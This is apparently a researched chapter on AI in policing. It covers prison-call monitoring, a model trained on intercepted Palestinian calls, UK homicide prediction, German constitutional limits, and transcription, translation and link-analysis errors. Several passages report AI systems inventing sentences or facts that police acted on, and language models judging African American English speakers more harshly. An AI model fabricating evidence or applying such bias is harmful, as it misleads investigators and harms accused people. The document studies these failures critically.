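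The live system scans conversations and flags passages that it classifies as suspicious, and human agents then decide whether to act on them. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, said the model can also analyse video calls, text messages and emails. He told MIT Technology Review that the aim is to detect when people are contemplating a crime, so that staff can step in earlier. That is much more ambitious than finding evidence of a past crime, and many more innocent conversations resemble contemplating a crime than resemble evidence of one.

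Securus says that monitoring has helped stop human trafficking, smuggling and gang activity. Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes* notes that the company gave no specific examples of how AI contributed. Securus also told MIT Technology Review that the tool looks for patterns across the whole communications system instead of targeting individuals, and that it helps understaffed prisons. The staffing problem is real, but the reassurance that the tool doesn't target individuals is weak, because it still has to process everyone's calls, and an alert eventually leads an agent to a particular person.

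Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* objects that prisoners know their calls are recorded but probably don't know the recordings are used to train AI. It adds that phone calls are often a prisoner's only way to communicate with family. Bianca Tylek, who directs the prison rights group Worth Rises, has called the resulting agreement coercive. She also objects that Securus charges prisoners for the calls while collecting their data, and pays them nothing for it. When MIT Technology Review asked whether prisoners could opt out of the training, Securus did not answer directly, saying that each facility sets its own recording policy.

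Relatives have an even stronger complaint than prisoners. Prisons limit many of a prisoner's rights because of a conviction, and jails can cite a criminal charge. Neither reason applies to relatives, who may also be paying for the call. They can hang up, but then they don't get to talk to the prisoner. A child who comes to the phone to say goodnight can't meaningfully consent.

Staying on a recorded jail call is poor evidence that someone freely agreed to the recording, let alone to its use in training a model, if the alternative is losing contact with family. *When Phone Calls Are Shut Off for Prisoners* (Quandt, 2026) describes the jail in Baxter County, Arkansas, where the sheriff shut off calls to family and friends in March 2025. The jail also bars visitors under seven. When Ian Tice spent three months there before trial, his two younger children, aged three and five, had no contact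 with him.

A facility that wanted real agreement could keep recording calls for security but exclude them from training by default, and include a call only if both people had agreed to it in advance. Securus would then have less training data, and that data might not be typical of prison calls. These are real drawbacks, but the company can't claim that people agreed unless it is willing to let them refuse.

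### Who pays for the monitoring

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, has ruled several times on whether prisoners and their families should pay for surveillance of their calls. A 2023 statute required it to keep prices "just and reasonable," ensure fair compensation for the companies, and consider the cost of necessary security measures.

In 2024 the FCC divided security costs into seven categories. It counted two in full when it calculated the price caps. It left the other five, including recording, call monitoring and voice biometrics, out of the lower end of the range from which it chose each cap. In June 2025 it postponed the caps. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote that the agency's steps could lead to "broader adoption of beneficial public safety tools", including advanced AI, Scripps News reported.

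The FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communication Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025), an order that companies had to follow from 6 April 2026, then changed the calculation to count every reported security cost towards the caps. Companies had reported $569.9 million of these costs. According to Prison Legal News, the effective cap is now 11 cents a minute at most prisons and between 10 and 19 cents at jails. The 2024 cap for prisons was 6 cents, so the maximum charge for a 15-minute call from most prisons has risen from 90 cents to $1.65.

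The FCC gave two reasons. The first was that the companies' figures were too muddled to separate the cost of providing calls from the cost of helping investigators. Some companies had grouped the blocking of forbidden numbers, which is part of running a prison phone service, with help for investigators. The second was that some jails had stopped offering calls because they could no longer pay for security. Baxter County gives the second reason some support, since the sheriff acted in response to the 2024 caps. The first reason is weaker because the order rewards companies for poor reporting. Commissioner Anna Gomez objected that companies have the data, fail to submit it, and then benefit from its absence.

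The FCC based the caps on costs from a survey it conducted in 2023, the year Securus began building its tools, so the caps don't directly cover the cost of its model. But the caps don't stop a company from spending its call revenue on AI, and the FCC plans to collect new figures before it sets permanent rates. Those rates could then openly account for AI costs.

The question is also still in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Securus, Pay Tel Looking to Drop Legal Challenge to Prison Phone Rates* reports that the two companies challenged the 2024 caps as too low, then moved to drop the case after the FCC raised them. Groups on the families' side continued their own challenge, arguing that even one of the two security categories counted in 2024 mainly serves law enforcement and surveillance, according to Communications Daily (2025). In October 2026 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld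 most of the 2024 rules. It left security costs to a separate challenge to the 2025 order, according to UCC Media Justice, a campaign group that is a party to the litigation and expects oral argument in 2027.

All of these proceedings are about money, so even if the families win, Securus could keep training its model on their calls as long as someone else pays for the training.

### An Israeli model trained on intercepted calls

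In March 2025 the Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was training a large language model on Palestinian phone calls and text messages it had intercepted in the occupied territories. Unlike the people on the prison calls, these Palestinians had no warning. A former military intelligence technologist had described the project in a public talk in 2024, and former officials confirmed its existence to the reporters.

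The builders wanted as much everyday speech as possible because existing models handled formal written Arabic much better than spoken dialects. A call about a child's birthday is no use to an officer running a wiretap, but it is useful for training a model because it shows how people talk. Training therefore gives an agency a reason to keep the calls that minimisation is meant to exclude.

The March report said the new model could speed up incriminating and arresting people, but the reporters could not establish whether the army had used it. In August 2025 the same outlets reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of millions of Palestinian calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Intelligence sources said that when officers wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, they searched the stored calls for one. The sources also described an older tool that rated text messages in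 the West Bank for suspicious words. The reported link to arrests is therefore through the archive and the older tool, and it comes from anonymous sources. The army said it could not discuss its methods in detail.

A military occupation is very different from an American county jail or a British police force, and it would be unfair to assume that ordinary police would behave the same way. But any agency with a large archive of calls could build a model by the same method. The only check that had a visible effect came from a supplier, Microsoft, whose terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In September 2025 it cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after a review found support for parts of the August report.

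### The homicide project in the United Kingdom

The British case concerns police and probation records, not phone calls. It is still useful because people who gave information to the police as victims or witnesses may have had it used in a project about murderers.

In 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents, obtained through freedom of information requests, on the Homicide Prediction Project. The Ministry of Justice ran the project with the Home Office, Greater Manchester Police and the Metropolitan Police in London. According to Statewatch, the agreement between the ministry and Greater Manchester Police recorded that the force had shared data on 100,000 to 500,000 people. Statewatch says these included suspects, victims, witnesses, missing people and people about whom police had safeguarding concerns. The data also covered mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability,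 and the ministry expected such "health markers" to have significant predictive power.

The Ministry of Justice describes a much narrower project. Its *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a reply to an earlier request, says the project studied people who had at least one conviction before 2015 and a full probation risk assessment, and that the ministry acquired police data only for that group. The reply describes the work as research that would not affect anyone's path through the justice system, and says there were no plans to give predictions to police for operational use.

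These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because someone with a conviction can also have been a victim or a witness, and police records on that person would cover all of those roles. The Guardian reported, from the documents, that the shared details included the age at which a person first appeared as a victim, including of domestic violence. That fits the ministry's claim that everyone in the study had a conviction. It also means that a woman with a conviction who once reported a violent partner may have supplied a variable for predicting whether she will kill. But Statewatch reads the agreement as covering people with no conviction, and the heavily redacted documents don't fully resolve the matter.

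British data protection law lets agencies reuse personal data for research, but not in connection with measures or decisions about a particular person. Statewatch found that the project's documents nonetheless refer to "future operationalisation". A study of whether police data improves predictions is a natural first step towards a tool that uses that data, and the victims and witnesses have no say in either the study or the tool.

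Outsiders have had little help checking any of this. In *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024), a later reply, the Ministry of Justice said that nobody had carried out an internal review of the project, and refused to answer the remaining questions because it had answered similar ones a year earlier. An internal ministry risk assessment rated the risk of the data being lost or intercepted as very low once it was encrypted. Encryption protects the records from theft, but it has no bearing on whether the ministry should have had them.

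The project has since changed its name to "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", according to Computing's *Government's 'murder prediction' tool is based on 'racist' data*. It seems to have ended in a research report, the Ministry of Justice's *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, whose aims closely match those the ministry had listed for the homicide project. The report responds to a 2021 request from the prime minister to investigate whether better data sharing between police and probation could improve risk assessments. The ministry had expected the work to finish by the end of 2024, and its replies do not describe a tool in use.

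### Does analysis add a new intrusion?

Defenders of secondary use can argue that police already have the data and may lawfully read every call in their archive, so it shouldn't matter if software reads the calls instead. Bloedorn, Carlisle and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Artificial Intelligence Application Approaches for Law Enforcement*, written for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the American government. They argue that AI can improve legally authorised methods "without introducing new levels of intrusion".

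This argument has some merit. If software finds the one relevant call among 5,000, no officer needs to listen to the other 4,999. The argument also fits American law's focus on the moment of collection. Bloedorn and colleagues do set limits. They say that agencies should never use AI to broaden their powers of collection, and that each source of data has its own restrictions, such as grand jury secrecy.

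The paper's own long-term plans undermine its general claim that analysis adds no intrusion, though. It envisages software that continuously reviews a police force's holdings to identify "individuals of interest". Police could not do that by hand, and someone whom the software picks out has lost some privacy even if every record was lawfully in the archive. The paper also classes predictive policing and the search for patterns in large data sets as highly intrusive. That ranking deserves limited weight, because the authors drafted the table with ChatGPT and Gemini, and it also puts routine report-writing in the highly intrusive group. Still, ranking kinds of analysis by how intrusive they are is hard to reconcile with the claim that analysis adds no intrusion.

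### The German court's test

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took the opposite position on 16 February 2023. The case concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse their stored data automatically to prevent crimes. Hesse already had a system for this, hessenDATA, built on software from the American company Palantir, but Hamburg had no such software.

The Court started from the right to informational self-determination, which it derives from the German constitution. This right gives people a say, within limits, over who uses information about them and for what. The Court found that automated analysis interferes with it, both because the analysis uses data for something other than the original purpose and because it can generate knowledge about people that was not in any single record. But the Court accepted that police have a legitimate need for the technology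 when they face serious crime and growing volumes of data.

For changes of purpose, the Court applied a test that German lawyers call *hypothetical re-collection*, from its 2016 judgment on the federal criminal police. Police must ask whether, if they didn't already have the data, the constitution would let them collect it for the new purpose by equally intrusive means. For most data, the new purpose must be serious enough to justify such collection, and the data must provide a specific lead. If the same authority keeps using the data for the same task and to protect the same interests, the purpose hasn't changed, and the rules are looser.

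The test is stricter when the original collection was more intrusive, so it protects wiretapped calls more than an address from a traffic report. The rules are strictest for data from bugged homes and covertly hacked devices. Police may reuse it only if there is a danger of the kind that would justify such surveillance.

Here is how the test would work for B's wiretapped calls, which police intercepted while investigating A for robbery:

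| Proposed reuse | Could police tap a phone for this? | Specific lead? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A's accomplice in the same robbery | Yes | Not needed, since the purpose is unchanged | Allowed |
| Investigating a murder that B mentioned on a call | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Checking whether B has shoplifted | No | Irrelevant | Not allowed |
| Training a general language model | There is no particular crime to assess | No | Not allowed on this basis; it would need a law of its own |

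The second kind of interference, new knowledge, needed separate limits. How intrusive an analysis is depends on which data goes in and what the software may do with it. The judges were concerned about complex methods that can nearly produce a full profile of someone, and about self-learning systems whose workings people can't follow. They also saw a risk that police would investigate people who had nothing to do with a crime but whose names appeared in the records. If a law leaves the data and methods unrestricted, police may use the analysis only when facts point to a sufficiently specific danger to especially important interests, such as life or liberty. The legislature may set a lower threshold if it restricts the data or methods.

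The Court ruled against both state laws. It struck down Hamburg's and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own. In the meantime, Hessian police could use the system only in cases connected with particularly serious crimes, and had to write out their reasons each time. They also had to exclude all data from wiretaps, bugged homes, hacked devices, phone records, long-term observation and undercover officers. This would have ruled out a platform like Autocrime, which exists to analyse wiretaps.

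The German test has drawbacks. It can hide a useful connection from police until they have a lead, even though the connection itself would sometimes have been their first lead. Police also can't apply the test to an archive that doesn't record how each item was collected, and many police databases mix everything together. Even so, the test accounts for the privacy harm better than an approach that considers only collection, which would miss part of B's loss. B lost some privacy when police intercepted the call, and loses more when software combines the call with C's photograph and D's interview to produce a claim about B that appears in none of them.

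### What German states did next

The judgment changed police data analysis in Germany but did not end it. Hesse amended its law in 2023 and kept hessenDATA. North Rhine-Westphalia also uses a Palantir system, and Bavaria passed a law in 2024 for its version, VeRA. The Society for Civil Rights, which helped bring the 2023 case, has filed new constitutional complaints against these states' laws. It argues, among other things, that the laws still expose the data of victims, witnesses and others who are not under suspicion.

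The broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk revealed that Bavaria had also tested VeRA on real people's data before that law existed. The state's data protection commissioner objected that the police had no legal basis for the tests. Testing is easy to overlook as a secondary use because nobody is investigating the people in the records, but a company's new software may still process every record.

Police in Baden-Württemberg also signed a contract with Palantir before the law permitted them to use the software. They signed in March 2025, and the state parliament passed the law that November, with a start planned for 2026. The law also lets police develop and train AI with personal data, and Berlin adopted a similar power in December 2025. These provisions at least treat training as a separate purpose that needs a statute, which is more than American law requires of Securus. It is doubtful that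 a general permission to train on police records meets the 2023 test, especially for wiretapped calls, since no specific danger or lead connects the people on those calls to the model.

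## Check that words were recorded and understood correctly

In August 2025 two detectives in Taylor, Michigan, questioned a man named Smith the day after his arrest. The government later gave the court an AI-generated transcript in which Smith says, "But I need to have an attorney here." The detectives kept questioning him. American police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer.

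Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording, in which Smith actually asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" Under Davis v. United States (1994), a request for a lawyer has to be unambiguous, and Berg held that this question was ambiguous. In June 2026 he refused to exclude Smith's statements, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026). No court reporter had checked the transcript, which the government had supplied only to help people follow the audio.

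Patrice (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, argues that the law is more at fault than the software, because ordinary people rarely ask for a lawyer as precisely as *Davis* requires. The criticism is fair, but while the rule stands, a case can depend on the exact wording of one sentence, and the transcript got that sentence wrong.

This error would have helped Smith. The opposite error, transcribing a real request as a question, could easily go unnoticed. Prosecutors would have no reason to challenge it, and an overworked defence lawyer might read the transcript without playing the recording.

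### Why a low error rate can mislead

Speech recognition software works out which sounds a recording contains, then predicts the most probable words to match them. When the sound is unclear, the software relies more on which words are probable, so its mistakes often read like normal English, as in "But I need to have an attorney here."

The usual measure of accuracy is the *word error rate*. A person writes out what the speakers really said, and the tester compares the software's version with it:

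Word error rate = (words changed + words dropped + words added) ÷ words spoken

Suppose D, the witness to the robbery, says 20 words to a detective, and two programs transcribe them:

| Version | Text | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What D said | Um, well, I didn't see B at the shop. You know, it was, like, dark and I was really scared. | | |
| Program 1 | I didn't see B at the shop. It was dark and I was really scared. | 5 words dropped | 25% |
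| Program 2 | Um, well, I did see B at the shop. You know, it was, like, dark and I was really scared. | 1 word changed | 5% |

Program 2 scores far better, but its transcript puts B at the scene of a robbery. The measure counts every word equally, so leaving out an "um" affects the score as much as leaving out a "not".

Real systems make the same kind of mistake. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) used CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's widely used Whisper model, to transcribe about five minutes of speech from existing recordings of each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each man had spoken into his own microphone in a quiet room. In one transcript, CrisperWhisper changed "I did look at that" to "I didn't look at that".

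The software made 1,341 errors, equal to about 10% of the transcripts. In 59% of the errors it replaced the speaker's words with others, and nearly nine in ten of those replacements changed the meaning. Many produced obvious nonsense, which a reader can spot, but about a quarter made sense and sounded like the original. That comes to around three such errors per minute of speech. Most would be harmless in a police file, but some involved the words that matter most to a detective. The software swapped "both of us" for "both of you", and it got "Bradford" right only 12 times out of 16, once turning it into "Brazil".

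The software also didn't show where it was uncertain. The researchers couldn't make out 69 passages. The software wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. Elsewhere, it left out eleven seconds of intelligible speech.

These results come from one system and a few speakers, and the developers have since released a newer version. Speech recognition has improved since 2005, when leading systems had error rates of 20 to 30%. The best now average about 4.4% on a public leaderboard, though they do worse on spontaneous conversation. An agency buying software should ask how often it gets names, pronouns and negatives wrong in police recordings, which the leaderboard doesn't measure. Some agencies don't publish even an overall error rate. Harrington and colleagues note that the British Ministry of Justice reports how many probation meetings its Justice Transcribe tool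 has summarised and how much time it may have saved, but not how accurate it is.

### Whose words come out wrong

An average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested the systems that Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft then sold. They used interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, and matched 2,141 short clips from each group by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

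The difference was even greater among the worst transcripts. The systems got more than half the words wrong in 23% of the clips of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of the clips of white speakers. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that the systems had trouble mainly with pronunciation, not vocabulary or grammar.

Human transcribers have a similar problem. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, about a third of the city's official pool. Nine speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, recorded 83 sentences from real speech. The researchers played each recording twice, loudly and clearly. Certification requires 95% accuracy, but the reporters transcribed only 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the sentences correctly.

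In 31% of the sentences, the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it. One speaker said, "He don't be in that neighborhood," meaning that he isn't usually there. A court reporter transcribed this as "We going to be in this neighborhood." Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones. In a blog post also called *Testifying While Black*, Jones and Kalbfeld explain that certification tests mostly use the speech of lawyers and judges.

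Software should also be compared with the transcripts police actually use, because they often don't have a perfect human one. Harrington, in *Written evidence (POL0002)*, told the British Parliament that experts very probably play no part in most cases where a recording contains relevant speech. Several forces said that clerks who normally transcribe interviews now also transcribe body-camera and doorbell footage. Software could do better in some of these cases, but only a test on the same recordings would show whether it does.

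The gap in error rates between speakers has not closed since 2020. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, it compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably in only two sets. For some accents, the error rate rose by as much as 65 points from one generation of systems to the next.

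Choosing the worst accent each time makes the gap look as large as possible. Many of the speakers were also reading prepared sentences in a second language, so the results may not apply to a native speaker on a tapped phone. However, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports that results for speakers of that dialect also remained uneven in 2024 tests of Whisper and similar models. An agency can't assume an update will help everyone, so it should repeat its tests each time the software changes.

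### Words that nobody said

Speech recognition can also invent whole sentences. In the 2024 study *Careless Whisper*, Allison Koenecke and other researchers ran Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they described violence. Recordings with long silences produced more of them. This is a particular concern for police interviews, because frightened people hesitate and officers sometimes stay silent to get them to talk.

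This problem seems to have become less common. CrisperWhisper's makers designed it to invent less, and the Bradford and Leicester transcripts contained only one error of this kind, a 15-word remark that appeared twice. But those transcripts came from clean recordings of one person at a time. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) describes a test of Whisper on police body-camera footage. Whisper did well on routine traffic stops, but in chaotic scenes it repeated phrases and missed important details, so the researchers added human correction.

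### Who said it

Software also has to match each line to a speaker, which is difficult when two people talk at once or when someone says only "yeah". If it picks the wrong person, the mistake won't affect the word error rate, because the standard calculation ignores who spoke. A transcript could list the detective as the speaker of every answer given by the person being questioned and still have a word error rate of 0%.

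In *AI vs. human transcription*, Reid, Abeyta and colleagues (2026) compared AI transcripts of 176 police body-camera videos with versions that people had edited. The AI captured much of the same wording but was noticeably worse at identifying speakers, especially when several people were talking. In a criminal investigation, it nearly always matters who said something. The researchers concluded that AI transcripts are suitable for searching large collections but shouldn't replace human work where the speaker's identity matters.

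Errors like these can get into a court's own records. In July 2026 the Indiana Court of Appeals complained about the official transcript of a trial involving a fatal overdose (404 Media, *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*). The transcript attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the judge, and an objection, presumably the defendant's, to the bailiff. The court suspected generative AI, but Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026) argues that ordinary speech recognition almost certainly made the errors and that the court reporter failed to correct them.

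The appeal judges could tell that the transcript had the wrong speaker because bailiffs don't make objections. Such an error is harder to spot in an interrogation. If the detective says "B was driving" and the software attributes the line to A, the transcript contains an accusation that A never made.

### Translation

Translation can also introduce errors. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them". Police released him after a few hours. According to press reports, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

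In United States v. Cruz-Zamora (2018), a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish speaker for permission to search his car. A federal judge excluded the drugs the trooper found, partly because the translated question may not have made sense to the driver.

Current systems translate much better than these did, and Calder and colleagues expect translation errors to be easier to control than many others because established tests exist. But they warn that dialect and idiom cause problems, and that software lacks the accreditation that British police require of human translators. If officers have a language model draft a statement from a translated interview, the model may repeat the translation's mistakes in fluent English.

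Police can't rely on an officer who was present to catch these errors. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that officers won't remember a whole conversation well enough to correct it, and that accuracy can fall when a victim is crying. It reports that Hertfordshire Constabulary, the force whose trial software invented a woman's description, has stopped using the tool.

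### What a perfect transcript can't fix

Even an accurate transcript can contain a false confession, because innocent people sometimes confess. More than a quarter of the Americans cleared by DNA evidence after a wrongful conviction had confessed or made incriminating statements.

False confessions are often convincing because the police have, perhaps unintentionally, supplied the details. In *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), the law professor Brandon Garrett studied about 40 people who had confessed to crimes before DNA evidence cleared them. All but two had given accurate details of the crime. Since they weren't there, they had most likely learned these details from the officers who questioned them, which lawyers call *contamination*.

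Contamination is particularly dangerous when software looks for agreement between documents. If an officer mentions a red car to A, and A later repeats it, the software can match A's words with the crime report and present the match as corroboration. To judge the match, a reviewer needs to know who mentioned the car first. Software can find every earlier mention within seconds, but only if police recorded the whole interview and any conversation before it.

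Suspects also bargain. In a 2005 experiment, Melissa Russano and colleagues accused students, some guilty and some innocent, of cheating on a problem they were supposed to solve alone. Without special tactics, 46% of the guilty students and 6% of the innocent ones signed a confession. When the interviewer offered a deal and played down the seriousness of cheating, the figures rose to 87% and 43%. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent students, the share of confessions that were false would rise from about one in nine to one in three. A student accused of cheating has much less to lose than a murder suspect, so the exact rates don't carry over to police interrogations. But the experiment shows that a tactic can produce more true confessions while making each confession less reliable.

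A suspect may also try to escape blame by accusing someone else. After the rape of a jogger in New York's Central Park in 1989, detectives questioned several teenagers for hours, and four of them confessed on video. They tended to play down their own part and blame the others. Courts convicted five teenagers, but in 2002 another man confessed, DNA evidence confirmed his account, and a judge threw out the convictions. Software that counted each boy's accusers would have treated the teenagers' statements as support for one another, although they all came from the same investigation.

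American law allows police to lie to suspects about the evidence, within limits. A judge can exclude a statement if police pressure made it involuntary. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2026) did so in the case of a woman whom an informant had accused of buying a gun for someone who couldn't legally own one. An accurate transcript may help a judge recognise such pressure, but the answers it records may still be involuntary.

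### How a suggestion becomes a claim

Suppose a detective tells A, "We know B drove you there." A says that B was at home. Forty minutes later the detective says that judges look kindly on people who cooperate, then asks, "So B was driving?" A answers, "I guess so, yeah."

A language model that summarises the interview could write, "A stated that B drove him to the scene." A link to the source would take the reader to "I guess so, yeah", which supports the summary. But the summary leaves out the denial and the hint of leniency, and attributes the detective's idea to A. If link analysis then adds the claim to a chart, the chart will show B as the getaway driver.

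People who check only the summary won't notice any of this. A better summary would show whether the suspect volunteered each fact, gave it in answer to an open question, or agreed to something the officer had said. It would also include earlier denials. In this example it would read, "After first saying that B was at home, A agreed with the detective's suggestion that B drove." That is only a few words longer and gives a prosecutor a much better idea of how weak the evidence is.

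### How errors move a case

The examples in Calder and colleagues show that the same error can push a case forward or stop it. An invented detail in a witness statement may make a weak case look strong enough for a charge. If an officer spots and deletes the detail, prosecutors in England and Wales should still list the earlier draft among their unused material. The defence can then argue that the witness changed their story, and a sound case may collapse.

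Omissions can do as much damage. Many language models filter offensive language and may delete or soften swear words in a transcript, translation or summary. The exact words may prove an offence. They also matter when someone is charged with resisting arrest and the court needs to know what the officer said. Unfamiliar slang can hide a reference to drugs or to a person's role in a deal, so detectives miss a real lead.

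Errors can also affect people who never have a trial. About 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court, which hears more serious crimes, end in a guilty plea. The prosecution may then rely on a police summary of the case, without any witness giving evidence. If the summary includes a threat the defendant never made, the judge may pass a harsher sentence because of it. The same claim may reappear in a risk assessment and count against the prisoner when the parole board considers release.

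Police have already relied on invented text when making a decision, though the text was not a transcript. In 2025 West Midlands Police helped to get fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv banned from a match. The force's intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable later told Parliament that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, and that he had previously believed officers found the match through Google.

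### Reading posts

The words of a social media post usually appear exactly as someone typed them, so the difficulty is knowing what they mean. In 2010, after snow closed an airport in northern England, Paul Chambers joked on Twitter that he would blow it up if it didn't reopen soon. A court convicted him of sending a menacing message, and the High Court didn't overturn the conviction until 2012. That year, American border officers turned away Leigh Van Bryan, a British tourist who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", by which he said he meant partying.

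Human officials made both mistakes, but software could repeat them far more often because it can search millions of posts for words like "destroy". The opposite mistake is also possible, since someone may disguise a genuine threat as a joke.

Slang and lyrics are especially easy to misread. Desmond Patton, a professor of social work, and his colleagues studied tweets by young people in Chicago neighbourhoods with gang violence. In a 2019 study, they found that graduate students and people who knew the community often labelled the same tweets differently. Patton's team had also hired young people formerly involved with gangs to explain posts that outsiders misunderstood. Some lines that seemed threatening were quotations from local rappers.

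The team's work also showed why ignoring every angry post would be a mistake. In a 2018 study, they found that posts about grief tended to come about two days before aggressive ones. A youth worker could use that pattern to offer support after a death, but a police system could use it to treat mourners as suspects.

Classifiers can learn the misunderstandings of the people who label their training data. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

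Large language models have also shown prejudice about dialect. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave several models, including GPT-4, short texts in either African American or standard American English. They then asked the models to judge the writer in a hypothetical trial, with no evidence about the crime. The models chose conviction in about 69% of trials for writers of African American English and 62% for writers of standard English. In a separate test about murder, they chose a death sentence in 28% of cases for writers of African American English and 23% for writers of standard English. These models are now old, so the figures don't describe current products, but a buyer can still use the method by giving a current system the same post in each dialect and checking whether its threat rating changes.

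Models also have to deal with features of a post that aren't words:

- **Emojis.** In a 2016 study by Hannah Miller and colleagues, people who saw the same emoji disagreed about whether it was positive, neutral or negative a quarter of the time. The picture can also differ between phones, so police may see a different face from the one that the sender chose.
- **Reposts.** C might share someone else's threat in order to condemn it. If police software extracts only the text and C's username, it makes C look like the author.
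- **Audience.** Friends may know that an insult is a running joke. The R Street Institute's *AI Is Appearing On Police Body Cameras* raises a similar concern about speech, warning that software could tag friendly swearing as hostile.

Police may not know who wrote a post, since friends share accounts and phones. Some software tries to identify authors by their style. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes a method that picked the right author from ten candidates about 85% of the time. That could help generate leads, but it is wrong about one time in seven and assumes that the real author is among the candidates. Authors are also harder to identify when they write with a chatbot's help.

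In American law, alarming words alone don't make a post a criminal threat. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show at least that the speaker recklessly ignored the risk that others would take the words as threats of violence. The text of a post may not show whether the speaker understood that risk. One page can also contain several kinds of speech. The Indiana Lawyer (2026) reported on a 2026 Indiana case in which a trial judge had ordered the removal of an entire Facebook page about local police. The appeals court protected criticism of a state trooper's work but not comments suggesting violence against him. Software makes a similar mistake when it gives an account a single threat score, because the score doesn't separate criticism from comments suggesting violence.

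### A procedure for checking

Transcribing speech by hand takes four to ten times as long as the recording, so police can't do it for every call. They can use automatic transcripts to find material, then listen carefully to the passages that could affect a decision and to a random sample to check how reliable the rest are.

1. **Draw a random sample.** If a checker finds no serious errors in *n* random passages, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, with about 95% confidence. So 300 clean passages suggest that serious errors affect fewer than 1%. In an archive of 100,000 passages, that could still mean nearly 1,000 errors.

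2. **Listen before reading.** The checker should write down the words before seeing the software's version, because a transcript changes what people think they hear. Harrington and colleagues missed several errors in their own first reviews despite their training in phonetics. In a related pilot study, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns.

3. **Count serious errors separately.** These include a wrong name, number, pronoun or speaker, a lost or added "not", and a question that became a statement. A second checker should go over the sample independently, and unclear passages should stay marked as unclear.

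4. **Compare groups of speakers.** The checker should report results by language, dialect and recording conditions, and separate officers from the people they question. An officer's body camera is closer to the officer's mouth than to anyone else's. Each group needs a large enough sample: if only 20 of the 300 passages come from speakers of one dialect, finding no errors in them is compatible with an error rate of nearly 15% for that group.

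5. **Check every passage that matters.** Before anyone relies on a quotation for a warrant, an arrest or a charge, a person should play the recording, including the questions that led up to the answer. For a foreign language, a qualified interpreter should do this. For a post, the checker should open the original with its images, replies and date, and ask someone familiar with the community if the meaning is in doubt.

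6. **Keep the recording linked to the text.** Each sentence in a transcript or summary should lead to the exact moment in the audio. Police should keep the original file, the software version, the instructions given to any language model, and every correction with its author's name. If someone corrects a transcript, the system should also flag every summary, chart and alert that used the old wording.

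## Test the links drawn between people

Police can transcribe all of B's calls correctly and still produce a chart that makes B look like A's accomplice. The chart shows that two people had contact but not why, and most contact between people has nothing to do with crime.

### How software draws the chart

In link analysis, each person is a point, or *node*, and each connection between two people is a line, or *edge*. Most programs also give the line a weight, so that a detective can tell a close relationship from a wrong number. The weight usually rises with the number of contacts and falls as they get older. One simple method counts a contact made today as 1 and halves its value every 30 days:

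Weight of a link = the sum, over all contacts, of 0.5^(age in days ÷ 30)

Suppose a contact's weight halves every 30 days, and B phoned A today and also 30, 60 and 90 days ago. Their link weighs 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or about 1.9. C tagged A in a photograph 300 days ago, so their link weighs only about 0.001 if the software uses the date of the tag. If it uses the date when police downloaded C's page, and they downloaded it today, C's link weighs 1, more than half as much as B's.

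Even a correct weight measures only how much two people are in touch, and people talk most to relatives, partners and colleagues. A chart of A's calls may therefore put A's mother near the centre and leave out a careful accomplice who never phones A.

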